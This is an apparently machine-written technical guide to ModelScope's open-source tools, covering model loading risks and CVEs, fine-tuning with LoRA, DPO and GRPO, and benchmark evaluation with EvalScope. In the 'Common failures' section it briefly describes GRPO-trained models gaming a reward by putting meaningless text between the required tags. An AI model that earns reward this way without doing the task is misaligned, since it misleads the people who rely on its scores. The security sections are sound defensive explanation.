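# ModelScope's open-source tools: the modelscope library, ms-swift, EvalScope and DiffSynth-Studio

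## The four tools and how they fetch and load a model

ModelScope is an online hub for AI models and datasets operated by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Most of its models have open weights, meaning their developers publish the parameters (the numbers set during training) and anyone may download, run and alter them within the terms of the licence. The team behind the hub also maintains free software for working with such models, including four packages that together let users download, adapt and test them.

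The modelscope library, a Python package, fetches models and datasets from the hub and can run many of the models. ms-swift trains language models and multimodal models, which also handle images, audio or video. ModelScope's *SWIFT (Scalable lightWeight Infrastructure for Fine-Tuning)* reports support for more than 600 text-only and 400 multimodal models. DiffSynth-Studio runs and trains diffusion models, which generate images and video. EvalScope runs benchmarks and measures how a model server performs under heavy traffic. Alibaba staff did much of this work. *SWIFT*, by Zhao, Huang and ten colleagues, lists their affiliation as the ModelScope Team at Alibaba Group, while ModelScope credits EvalScope to the "ModelScope Community".

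The packages work together, but a user can use one without the others. ms-swift uses the modelscope library's code to download a model that the user names from the hub. After training, ms-swift can serve the model through an OpenAI-compatible API, and EvalScope can query it given only the server's address, a model name and an access key. EvalScope can therefore also test models trained elsewhere.

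### Terms

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a company's past answers to customers. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model and trains two small matrices, B and A, for each large weight matrix W that the user wants to adapt. The adapted layer then uses

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, so training adjusts 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The change to W can then have a rank of at most 8, which limits how far training can change the layer. B normally starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. The user can save B and A in a small file, called an adapter, and share it with anyone who has the model. The user can also add BA to W to get an ordinary model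 again.

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Seven billion parameters take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A chat template is the exact text format a model was trained on for conversations, including the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A model given a different format may answer badly or fail to stop.

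### Downloading and running a model

The modelscope library began as a way to run models rather than just to fetch them. Its earliest listed releases date from 7 December 2022, and the interfaces that ModelScope (2026) presents in the README for version 1.39.0 still reflect that period. The central one is the pipeline. The user names a task and, if desired, a model; the library downloads the model, prepares the input, runs it and returns the result. This call splits a Chinese sentence into words:

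```python
from modelscope.pipelines import pipeline

segment = pipeline('word-segmentation',
    model='damo/nlp_structbert_word-segmentation_chinese-base')
segment('今天天气不错,适合出去游玩')
```

The output is the same sentence ("The weather is nice today, good for an outing") with spaces between the words. Other pipelines take images, audio or video. The code for removing the background from a portrait, for instance, has the same structure with a different task name.

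For training, the `MsDataset` class loads a dataset from the hub and renames its columns to the ones a model expects, and a Trainer runs the training loop. ModelScope's example trains a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters for ten passes over a collection of Chinese poems. The user chooses a trainer written for that kind of model and gives it the model's name, the training and evaluation data, and a folder for the results. ms-swift has largely taken over training for today's language models.

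Supporting so many kinds of model makes the library complicated to install. Language, vision, audio, multimodal and scientific models each need their own extra packages. Some audio models, according to the README, work only with Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1.15.4 on Linux, but the current library requires Python 3.10 or later. Anyone who needs one of these models has to install an old release, which lacks any security fixes made since.

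Many people want only the files. In June 2026 the team began releasing a separate package for them, modelscope-hub, and the main library now depends on it for access to the hub. The package needs only four common Python libraries. One command fetches a complete model, here a small one from Alibaba's Qwen family:

```
ms-hub download Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B
```

The client downloads a snapshot, meaning every file in the repository at one version, into a cache, a local folder that later calls check before they use the network. An offline setting makes the client return the cached copy without network access, and another option writes the files to a folder the user chooses. In version 0.7.2, dated 24 November 2026, the client resumes interrupted transfers and compares each file's size and SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hub's record where the hub supplies one. If some files fail,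 the command ends with an error but keeps the finished ones for the next attempt (ModelScope, 2026). The package also has a patch that redirects calls meant for Hugging Face, the largest model hub, to ModelScope, so existing scripts can switch source with little rewriting. The package is still alpha software, and version 0.6.0 removed some parameters outright, so a script that depends on it should specify an exact version.

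The download is enough for anyone who will load the model with other software, such as Hugging Face's transformers library or the inference server vLLM. Users need the full library to run models whose code is part of it, as with many of the older vision and speech models, or to use the pipeline interface.

### Why loading a file can run code

Downloading a model stores files on a disk. Loading it can do a good deal more, for two separate reasons.

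One is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and whoever writes the file can include a call to any function on the machine. PyTorch, which runs most of these models, has long saved weights this way, so a file that appears to hold only numbers can start a program when Python loads it.

The other is code in the repository itself. A model with a new architecture may need Python files that standard libraries don't yet include, so its developers publish them next to the weights. A setting named `trust_remote_code` makes the loading software import and run those files with the user's full permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such files in 3,193 of the 68,736 ModelScope repositories it examined, or 4.65%, compared with 1.74%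 on Hugging Face. It describes three attacks: publishing a doctored copy of a popular model, hijacking a trusted account, and tampering with a mirror or a cache. In the hundreds of developer discussions it reviewed, many users thought the setting only allowed metadata to be loaded.

The share of this code that is dangerous is harder to establish. One scanner, Semgrep, flagged risky coding practices rather than attacks in 15.94% of the ModelScope repositories with custom code, mostly unsafe handling of pickle-type files. A separate search for known malware patterns matched 200 repositories, but the great majority of matches were to a 3D file format. The stronger finding is that, as of October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning of uploads on the ModelScope hub, and the only warnings they found there came after the download. Hugging Face scans every upload with several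 tools.

### The ms-swift flaws of 2025

In mid-2025, security researchers disclosed several ways to make ms-swift run an attacker's code. Public databases list each under an identifier, usually a CVE number, and most add a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard.

CVE-2025-50472 arose because ms-swift kept information about cached models in a hidden file ending in `.mdl` and opened it with pickle, Python's unsafe loader. Anyone who trained from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) prepared by an attacker would run the attacker's code, and training would then continue normally, with no visible sign of the attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50472* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw at 9.8 and lists versions through 2.6.1 as vulnerable. It names no fix, but the release after 2.6.1 was 3.0.0, so the 3.x and 4.x versions fall outside the listed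 range.

The adapter flaw, GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3, affected a more common use, since people share adapters so that others can build on them. ms-swift opened adapter files in the older PyTorch format with `torch.load`, which could execute pickle instructions. Anyone who loaded a stranger's adapter with ms-swift 3.6.3 or earlier was at risk if they used a PyTorch version before 2.6, which made a restricted loader the default. ms-swift accepted PyTorch versions back to 2.0. According to OSV's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, ms-swift disabled `torch.load` from version 3.7. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (2025) still lists no solution, although its list of affected versions also stops at 3.6.3.

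CVE-2025-50460 is a much narrower problem. ms-swift's test script, `tests/run.py`, read a settings file in YAML, a common text format, in a way that let the file create arbitrary Python objects. An attacker would have to control that file, and the victim would have to run the script with version 5.3.1 or earlier of PyYAML, the library that reads YAML. This is much more likely to affect a developer working on ms-swift, or an automated testing system, than someone fine-tuning a model. *CVE-2025-50460* (2025), in the US National Vulnerability Database, recommends PyYAML 5.4 or later and the safe loading function. The GitLab Advisory Database links to a code change but lists no fixed release.

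OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1683* (2026) gives this YAML flaw two scores: 9.8, "critical", under CVSS 3.1, and 2.3, "low", under CVSS 4.0. The high score describes an attack that needs nothing from the victim and gives the attacker complete control. The low score describes one that needs certain conditions and some involvement from the victim, and does limited damage. The low score matches the description of the flaw much better on what the attack needs, though code that runs with a developer's permissions could do more than limited damage. A company that prioritizes repairs by the 3.1 score alone would fix this test script before the adapter flaw, which GitLab scores at 8.8.

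A fourth flaw from the same weeks, CVE-2025-41419, allowed command execution through ms-swift's web page for starting training jobs. OSV's *GHSA-7c78-rm87-5673* (2025) rates its severity 5.1, and *CVE-2025-41419*, by the security company Kodem, lists 3.7.0 as the fixed release.

### Later advisories

The modelscope library has had similar security flaws, and one may still be open. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-51427* (2026), versions before 1.27.0 would run a Python module named in a model's configuration file. The team released 1.27.0 in June 2025, but GitLab's entry dates from May 2026, so users who relied on that database alone would have learned of the flaw eleven months after the fix. The security company Aikido describes another way to run code, through plugins, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.28.0. The fix was to require users to turn on `trust_remote_code`, which is off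 by default, before such code can run.

According to NetEase News, version 1.37.1, of May 2026, makes an exception to that default by treating models from Alibaba's `iic` and `damo` accounts as trusted even if the user has not turned the setting on. The word-segmentation model in the example above comes from `damo`. Users see no prompt for Alibaba's own models, but an attacker who took over either account could publish code that runs without one.

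The most important current flaw is CVE-2026-84202, published on 1 September 2026. The library reads YAML configuration files with PyYAML's unsafe loader, so a malicious file can run code when a user loads the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-84202* (2026) scores it 8.7 and lists every version through 1.40.0 as affected. HOL Guard's *ModelScope through 1.40.0 Unsafe YAML Deserialization in Model Config Loading* (2026) found no reported fix and no record of attacks when its sources were last checked on 16 October.

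The most serious recent vulnerability listed for ms-swift affects model serving. In version 4.5.2, the server fetches any image, audio or video address in a request without checking it. OSV's *CVE-2026-85686* (2026) explains that an outsider can use this to make the server contact machines inside a private network, or the internal address where a cloud provider keeps a machine's credentials. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* shows that version 4.5.3 was out by early October, but it is unclear whether that version fixes the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-10801* describes a weak hash in ms-swift's image cache, which an attacker could exploit only locally and with difficulty. EvalScope appears to have no published advisory, which may only mean that fewer people have examined it.

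### Loading a model safely

The most useful habit is to prefer safetensors files. This format holds numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute. The hub client can restrict a download to the file types a model needs:

```python
from modelscope_hub import HubApi

HubApi().download_repo("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B", "model",
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json"])
```

The filter excludes pickle files, Python scripts and the YAML files that CVE-2026-84202 depends on. Some models store their tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, in other formats, which the user must add. After the download, it is best to pass the local folder to the loading program, because passing the model's name may trigger a new download of the whole repository.

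PyTorch's restricted loader is a weaker substitute. It is meant to accept weights and refuse other instructions, but in versions before 2.10.0 a specially built file could corrupt memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026).

If a model does need code from its repository, the user should read that code and then pin the revision by requesting one exact commit instead of the latest one. Pinning, which Siddiq and colleagues also recommend, protects against later changes made through a hijacked account, but not against code that was already malicious when the user pinned it. The hash check has the same limit, because it confirms only that the file matches the one on the hub, even if an attacker uploaded it.

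Current versions fix most of the vulnerabilities described above. Loading other people's adapters safely in ms-swift requires at least version 3.7. An ms-swift server that outsiders can reach needs a version newer than 4.5.2 and a firewall that blocks its access to internal addresses. Upgrading the modelscope library may not be enough, because the YAML flaw is still open. Turning off `trust_remote_code` does not fully protect users either. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) reports that repository code could run in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, even with the setting off.

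An unfamiliar model is therefore best loaded in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or access keys and can reach only the folders it needs. The user can also download the files and then disconnect from the network before loading them. With both precautions, any hidden code has little to steal and no way to send it out.

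## Fine-tuning with ms-swift and DiffSynth-Studio

ms-swift turns fine-tuning into a single command. The user names a model, one or more datasets and a training method; the program downloads the files, converts the data, trains the model and saves the result. In the README for version 4.6.1, ModelScope gives an example that takes about ten minutes and 13 GB of memory on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card (GPU) with 24 GB. Its main settings are:

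```
swift sft --tuner_type lora \
    --model Qwen/Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 \
    --dataset 'swift/self-cognition#500' \
              'AI-ModelScope/alpaca-gpt4-data-en#500' \
              'AI-ModelScope/alpaca-gpt4-data-zh#500' \
    --model_name swift-robot --model_author swift \
    --lora_rank 8 --lora_alpha 32 --learning_rate 1e-4 \
    --gradient_accumulation_steps 16 \
    --per_device_train_batch_size 1 --num_train_epochs 1
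```

`sft` stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers, and `#500` takes 500 rows from a dataset. Two of the datasets hold general questions and answers, in English and Chinese. In the third, ms-swift inserts the chosen name and author into the answers, so the trained model introduces itself as swift-robot instead of Qwen.

### From dataset to adapter

The model loader fetches the model from the ModelScope hub, unless the user gives a local folder or adds `--use_hf true` to use Hugging Face. It then patches known problems, such as layers that expect different number formats.

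Datasets store conversations in different formats, so ms-swift converts each conversation into a standard list of messages. Each message has a role (system, user or assistant) and text. Users can supply their own data in this format as a JSON, JSONL or CSV file.

ms-swift then applies the chat template and turns the result into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that the model processes. It also produces labels, which determine the tokens that count towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. In supervised fine-tuning these are normally the tokens of the assistant's answers, while the user's question serves only as context.

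For each of these tokens, the trainer computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It processes one row at a time and adds up the gradients from 16 rows before it updates the adapter. If ms-swift holds back no rows for evaluation, 1,500 rows give 1,500 / 16 = 93.75, or about 94 updates. The `lora_alpha` setting controls the adapter's strength. The software multiplies the product BA by alpha divided by rank, here 32 / 8 = 4, before adding it to the original weights. Four billion parameters at 16 bits each take 8 GB of the 13 GB. The rest holds the adapter, the optimizer state and the intermediate results of each pass.

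The run leaves a checkpoint folder with the adapter and a settings file, `args.json`. To try the result, the user passes the folder to `swift infer`, which reads the model's name from that file. The user can then keep the adapter separate or merge it into the base model. A server can hold several separate adapters for one base model and switch between them by name, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Running `swift export --merge_lora true` produces a merged model that most other software can load. The export command can also quantize the model, upload it to the hub or package it for Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer.

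Asking the model its name is a quick way to check that all these steps worked, but a correct answer isn't evidence that 1,500 rows can teach a difficult skill.

### Full training, LoRA and the alternatives

LoRA is one of more than a dozen methods in ms-swift. Zhao and colleagues compared ten of them on Qwen-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, using one A100 GPU with 80 GB. These are six of the results:

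| Method | Memory (GiB) | Speed (samples per second) | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.5 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Q-GaLore | 41.5 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-Pro | 38.1 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| LoRA+ | 32.4 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoRA | 32.4 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| LISA | 31.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |

Q-GaLore compresses the gradients, LLaMA-Pro trains newly added layers, LoRA+ uses different learning rates for LoRA's A and B matrices, and LISA trains a few randomly chosen layers at a time.

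Most of the difference in memory comes from gradients and optimizer data. Full fine-tuning stores four numbers for each parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages for the optimizer. At 16 bits per number, this takes about 57.5 GiB for 7.7 billion parameters. LoRA also stores the weights, which take about 14.4 GiB, but it stores the other three numbers only for the 17.9 million parameters it adds.

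However, LoRA processed a third fewer samples per second than full fine-tuning, probably because every adapted layer has two extra matrices to multiply. LoRA's main advantage is that the job fits on a smaller GPU.

The losses are close. A loss of 0.95 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 39%, compared with 36% at 1.01 and 35% at 1.06. The comparison may also be unfair to LoRA, because every method used the same learning rate, 0.00005. *MS-SWIFT*, a tutorial from the developers of the Qwen models, uses 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning.

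Loss is also a poor guide to how well a model does a task. In a separate test of tool use with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Zhao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning raised the share of correct actions from 54.7% to 60.0%, while LoRA raised it to 57.0%. But LoRA cut the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 0.9%, and full fine-tuning cut it only to 2.6%. A developer who most wants to avoid hallucinations might prefer the LoRA model despite its lower accuracy.

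More recent figures cover memory rather than quality. Qwen fine-tunes Qwen3-8B with LoRA in 22 GB of memory and about half an hour. Its full fine-tuning example for the same model needs four GPUs with 60 GB each, but also allows texts four times as long. ModelScope says fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with quantized weights takes at least 9 GB.

### Giving some tokens more weight

The `loss_scale` setting in ms-swift multiplies the loss on chosen tokens. This can help when training a model to use tools, because one wrong word in a tool's name or arguments can make the whole call fail, yet the ordinary loss gives that word no more weight than any other.

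Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA, tripling the weight of tool names and arguments. Training without the extra weight raised action accuracy from 36.2% to 55.7% and cut hallucinations from 15.7% to 4.9%. Adding the weight brought accuracy to 58.2% and hallucinations to 1.6%. On tasks outside the training domain, the weighting raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.4%.

Another table in the same paper casts doubt on the size of this effect. It gives a LoRA version of the same model an accuracy of only 44.7% and a hallucination rate of 15.1%. The untrained model's scores are identical in both tables, so the test was evidently the same. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the gap, and they list only one set of training settings. Some unreported difference between the runs changed accuracy by 11 points, over four times the 2.4 points they attribute to the weighting. The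 weighting may well help, but measuring by how much would take several runs of each version.

### Training on preferences with DPO

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer to copy. Often it is easier to say which of two answers is better, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs. The user supplies prompts x, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss for one pair is

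L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β sets how far the model must move from its starting point to reduce the loss by a given amount.

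At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 2 log 2 = 1.386, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. With LoRA, the frozen copy needs no extra memory for weights, because the software can get π₀ by switching the adapter off.

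The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. For preference training, ms-swift's web interface plots the answers' log-probabilities and the margin between them. A steady fall in the preferred answer's log-probability is a warning sign.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

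Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a number in mathematics or code that must pass tests. For these the user can supply prompts and a reward function instead of model answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and compares each score with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose one of four answers is correct, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage A of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5.) Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. For each token it maximizes

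min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability much further in one round. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time. The prompts should therefore be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not nearly always.

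GRPO takes a lot of compute because it samples several answers to each problem. Qwen's example trains Qwen3-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers to each, so one pass over the data requires about 80,000 answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The example uses eight GPUs with about 70 GB of memory each, and vLLM generates the answers. The built-in accuracy reward in ms-swift needs a column with the correct solutions. ms-swift also passes any other columns to the reward function, so users can write their own checks.

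A simpler option is to sample answers with `swift sample`, discard the wrong ones and run supervised fine-tuning on the rest. The same command can collect answers from a larger model to train a smaller one.

### When Megatron is worth the trouble

Training a large model takes more memory than one GPU has. By default, ms-swift can use the DeepSpeed library to divide the memory load among GPUs. DeepSpeed's ZeRO-2 method divides the gradients and optimizer states, and ZeRO-3 also divides the weights. Megatron-SWIFT instead uses Nvidia's Megatron software, which can split the computation in several ways.

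How much Megatron speeds up training depends on the kind of model. ModelScope's *Quick Start* compares the speed of full fine-tuning on A800 GPUs. For Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token, a step on eight GPUs took 9.0 seconds with Megatron and 10.3 with ZeRO-2. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A step on 16 GPUs took 9.6 seconds with Megatron and 91.2 with ZeRO-3, while ZeRO-2 ran out of memory. Megatron can keep different experts on different GPUs and move the tokens between them. ZeRO-3 has to collect each layer's weights before using it, which probably accounts for much of the delay.

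ModelScope's advice to use Megatron for mixture-of-experts models is therefore sound, though its "10x" speedup appears to come from this one comparison with ZeRO-3. For LoRA on a small dense model, Megatron adds work for little gain. It requires several more packages, some of which the user may have to compile. A job on several machines also needs a shared cache folder, or it may hang because the machines prepare the data differently. Users once had to convert the weights to Megatron's format and back, but a component released in November 2025 largely removes this step by letting them start from ordinary model files.

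### Common failures

A wrong chat template often goes unnoticed until the user moves the trained model to other software. Stray markers in the answers are a typical sign, and a normal training loss doesn't rule the problem out. According to ModelScope's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, `swift sft`, `swift rlhf` and `swift infer` apply the chat template by default, but `swift pt`, the command for pre-training on plain text, does not. A good test is to run the same prompts through `swift infer` and the final server with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. If only the server's answers are bad, its template is the likely cause.

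Fine-tuning a reasoning model on short answers alone can train away its habit of writing out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen suggests leaving the reasoning part of each example empty and excluding it from the loss with `--loss_scale ignore_empty_think`.

A model overfits when it memorizes its training examples instead of learning something general. The training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out rows starts to rise. A gap between the two losses is not enough to diagnose overfitting, since every method in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues ended with one (a training loss of 0.53 to 0.62 and an evaluation loss of about 1). The ten-minute example runs for 94 updates and evaluates the model only every 50, which is too rarely to show a trend. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new data doesn't cover, including the model's safety training, so the user should test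 more than the target task.

A model trained with GRPO can learn to earn reward without doing the task. Zhao and colleagues describe a reward for placing the reasoning and the answer between set tags. A model can earn it by putting meaningless text between the tags. A reward for correct final answers doesn't catch faulty reasoning that ends in a lucky guess. The usual sign of these problems is a rising reward with no improvement on a separate test. Qwen's example turns on `--log_completions`, which records the sampled answers for the user to read.

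Version conflicts usually appear earlier, as import errors or unknown settings. ms-swift depends on fast-changing libraries, and version 4.6.1 requires PEFT (which implements LoRA) below 0.21 and TRL (which provides preference training) below 1.0. Old instructions make this worse. The Megatron guide quoted above requires TRL below 0.25, while the current README recommends 0.29.1. Qwen's tutorial still uses `--train_type` where the README uses `--tuner_type`. It is safest to give each project its own environment, use the documentation for the installed version and record the package versions that worked.

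### Image and video models with DiffSynth-Studio

DiffSynth-Studio trains diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image or video remains. The user supplies images or videos with descriptions. For each example, the program takes a compressed version of the image, x₀, draws random noise, x₁, and mixes them at a random noise level s between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁

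The model receives the mixture, the description and the noise level, and predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from image to noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. ModelScope's *Basic Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that training uses one random noise level at a time because computing gradients through the whole sequence of steps would take far too much time and memory.

Separate encoders compress the image and process the text. They normally stay frozen, so split training can run them once, save their output to disk and then train without them in memory. ModelScope's *Two-Stage Split Training* still labels the feature experimental. FP8 storage keeps frozen weights in 8 bits and converts them back for each calculation, which saves memory but no time. Offloading holds the weights in the computer's main memory and moves each layer to the GPU only when needed. According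 to ModelScope's *Offload Training*, offloading typically makes training 2 to 10 times slower and works on only one GPU, so it suits people who could not otherwise train the model.

DiffSynth-Studio supports models including Qwen-Image, Z-Image and several FLUX versions for images, Wan and LTX-2 for video, and ACE-Step for music. Running Qwen-Image takes at least 8 GB of GPU memory with memory management on, according to ModelScope's *Qwen-Image*; training needs more. In June 2026 the team released Image-to-LoRA V2, which generates a style adapter from images in a single pass, replacing hours of training.

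ModelScope's *DiffSynth-Studio* describes the package as a research tool and recommends a sister project, DiffSynth-Engine, for stable, faster deployment in industry. Two developers do most of the work on DiffSynth-Studio, and the team warns that fixes may be slow. A company could reasonably train an adapter in Studio and serve it with Engine, after checking that Engine supports the model.

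## Evaluating a model with EvalScope

EvalScope gives a model a set of test questions, marks the answers and reports a score. The model can be one that a developer has just fine-tuned, an open-weight model from the hub or a commercial service. This command tests a small Qwen model:

```
evalscope eval --model Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct \
    --datasets gsm8k arc --limit 5
```

GSM8K contains school math word problems. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions, split into an easy set and a hard set. The limit applies separately to GSM8K and each ARC set, so the model answers 15 questions in all.

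### From question to score

EvalScope can download the model and run it on the user's machine, as the command above does, or query a server that already runs it. Querying a server is better for a model that will be deployed, because the score then reflects the server's chat template, quantization and settings as well as the weights.

EvalScope puts each question into a prompt, and its *LLM评测集*, a Chinese-language list of text benchmarks, gives the exact wording. The ARC prompt asks for a reply of the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]". Most mathematics prompts ask the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command. For some benchmarks, the prompt also includes solved examples, known as few-shot examples, before the question. C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, uses five by default, and the reasoning test BBH uses three.

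A scoring program extracts the letter or number from the model's reply and compares it with the correct answer. EvalScope averages the results and saves a report. Its web dashboard shows the individual replies. Since April 2026, EvalScope can also record response times during the same run, so someone who quantizes a model can compare the gain in speed with the loss in accuracy.

The extraction step can mark correct answers wrong. EvalScope acknowledges this for MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, where the matching rules can't cover every way of writing an answer. Fine-tuned models are especially prone to it. A model trained on short, informal answers may stop using the requested format, which lowers its score even if it still solves the problems. The quickest way to check for this is to read some of the replies marked wrong.

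EvalScope runs these evaluations with its own code, called the native backend. It can also use other evaluation frameworks as backends: OpenCompass for text, VLMEvalKit for images and video, and RAGEval for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. RAGEval also tests the embedding models that find similar passages and the rerankers that sort them by relevance. According to EvalScope's *Introduction*, the native backend includes more than 40 multimodal benchmarks, and VLMEvalKit remains as a compatibility option. For most text and image tests, the main reason to use an outside backend is to reproduce someone else's result from it.

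### How much a score can vary by chance

In EvalScope's sample output for this test, the Qwen model scores 40% on GSM8K, 80% on easy ARC questions and 40% on hard ones. Each set has only five questions, so a score of 40% means two correct answers, and its 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%. The gap between the two ARC scores is also weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy. If the model's true accuracy were 60% on both sets, scores at least this far apart would occur about a third of the time.

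For larger samples, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score and n the number of questions. On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, a score of 40% has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points. A five-question run is useful for checking that the software works, but the user should remove the limit before drawing conclusions about the model. Some well-known benchmarks are small even when complete. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so a score of 50% has an interval of about 33% to 67%.

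Because a fine-tuned model and its original answer the same questions, comparing them also requires counting the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose the tuned model gets 26 more GSM8K questions right, a gain of 2 points. If the models differ on 100 questions, the tuned model is right on 63 of them and the original on 37, a split that would rarely happen by chance. If they differ on 400, the split is 213 to 187, which could easily happen by chance.

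### Several attempts at each question

Most models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Since November 2025, EvalScope has offered several ways to combine the results of repeated attempts. Two of them, pass@k and pass^k, measure very different things despite their similar names.

The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a model produces n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the standard estimates are

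pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 4 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers. In 20 of them all three are wrong, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. In only 4 are all three correct, so pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%.

The pass@k metric suits a programmer who can test three proposed fixes and keep one that works. If a company's model handles refunds without supervision, pass^k is the better measure, because customers need the model to be right every time. Reporting only pass@k can make an unreliable model look very good.

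### When another model does the marking

A program can't easily mark an essay, so some benchmarks use a second language model as a judge. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. In Chinese SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the judge labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted.

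EvalScope's arena mode uses the same kind of comparison to rank models the user chooses. In its example, Qwen2.5-72B wins 69.3% of its comparisons with the 7B version, with an interval of about 56% to 82%. The larger model is probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

A judge can also check answers that the extraction rules rejected, as EvalScope suggests for MATH-500. This lets correct answers in unusual formats count. But a judge that checks only rejected answers can only raise a score, so results with and without this check aren't comparable.

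Judge models can be biased, often toward longer answers. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled win rate meant to correct for this, but EvalScope's *LLM Benchmarks* lists that measure as unsupported. Fine-tuning that only made a model wordier could therefore raise its AlpacaEval score. AlpacaEval's official judge is a 2023 preview version of GPT-4, and results from a newer judge can't be compared with the published ones.

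### Why two scores may not be comparable

A model could do better on one benchmark than another simply because the prompt suits it. For example, C-Eval and C-MMLU both test knowledge with multiple-choice questions in Chinese, but in EvalScope's benchmark list, C-Eval has five solved examples and C-MMLU has none. Only the C-MMLU prompt includes an instruction to think step by step.

The same list has different prompts for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. People often compare a model's scores on an older and a newer exam to look for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. A lower score on AIME 2025 might suggest contamination, but the different prompt could also contribute to the drop. Another edition of EvalScope's documentation gives AIME 2025 the shorter prompt that the list uses for AIME 2024, so the default prompt for the same benchmark has differed between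 releases.

Generation settings can matter more than the prompt. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K2.6 model scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 98,304 tokens per answer. EvalScope's example command for custom settings sets the limit to 512 tokens, which would cut off most reasoning models long before they finished an AIME problem.

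EvalScope 1.11.0, released on 24 August 2026, introduced "published evaluation versions", which are intended to make benchmark results reproducible. A version label helps if it lets readers identify the prompt and scoring rules behind a result. It can't remove contamination or prevent a company from changing a judge model available only through its API. Users still need to report any settings they changed. When comparing two models, running both oneself under identical conditions is safer than comparing a new result with a published score.

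### Testing agents

On 15 May 2026, EvalScope added a mode for testing agents, which work in steps, calling tools and using the results. Ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, score one reply to each question.

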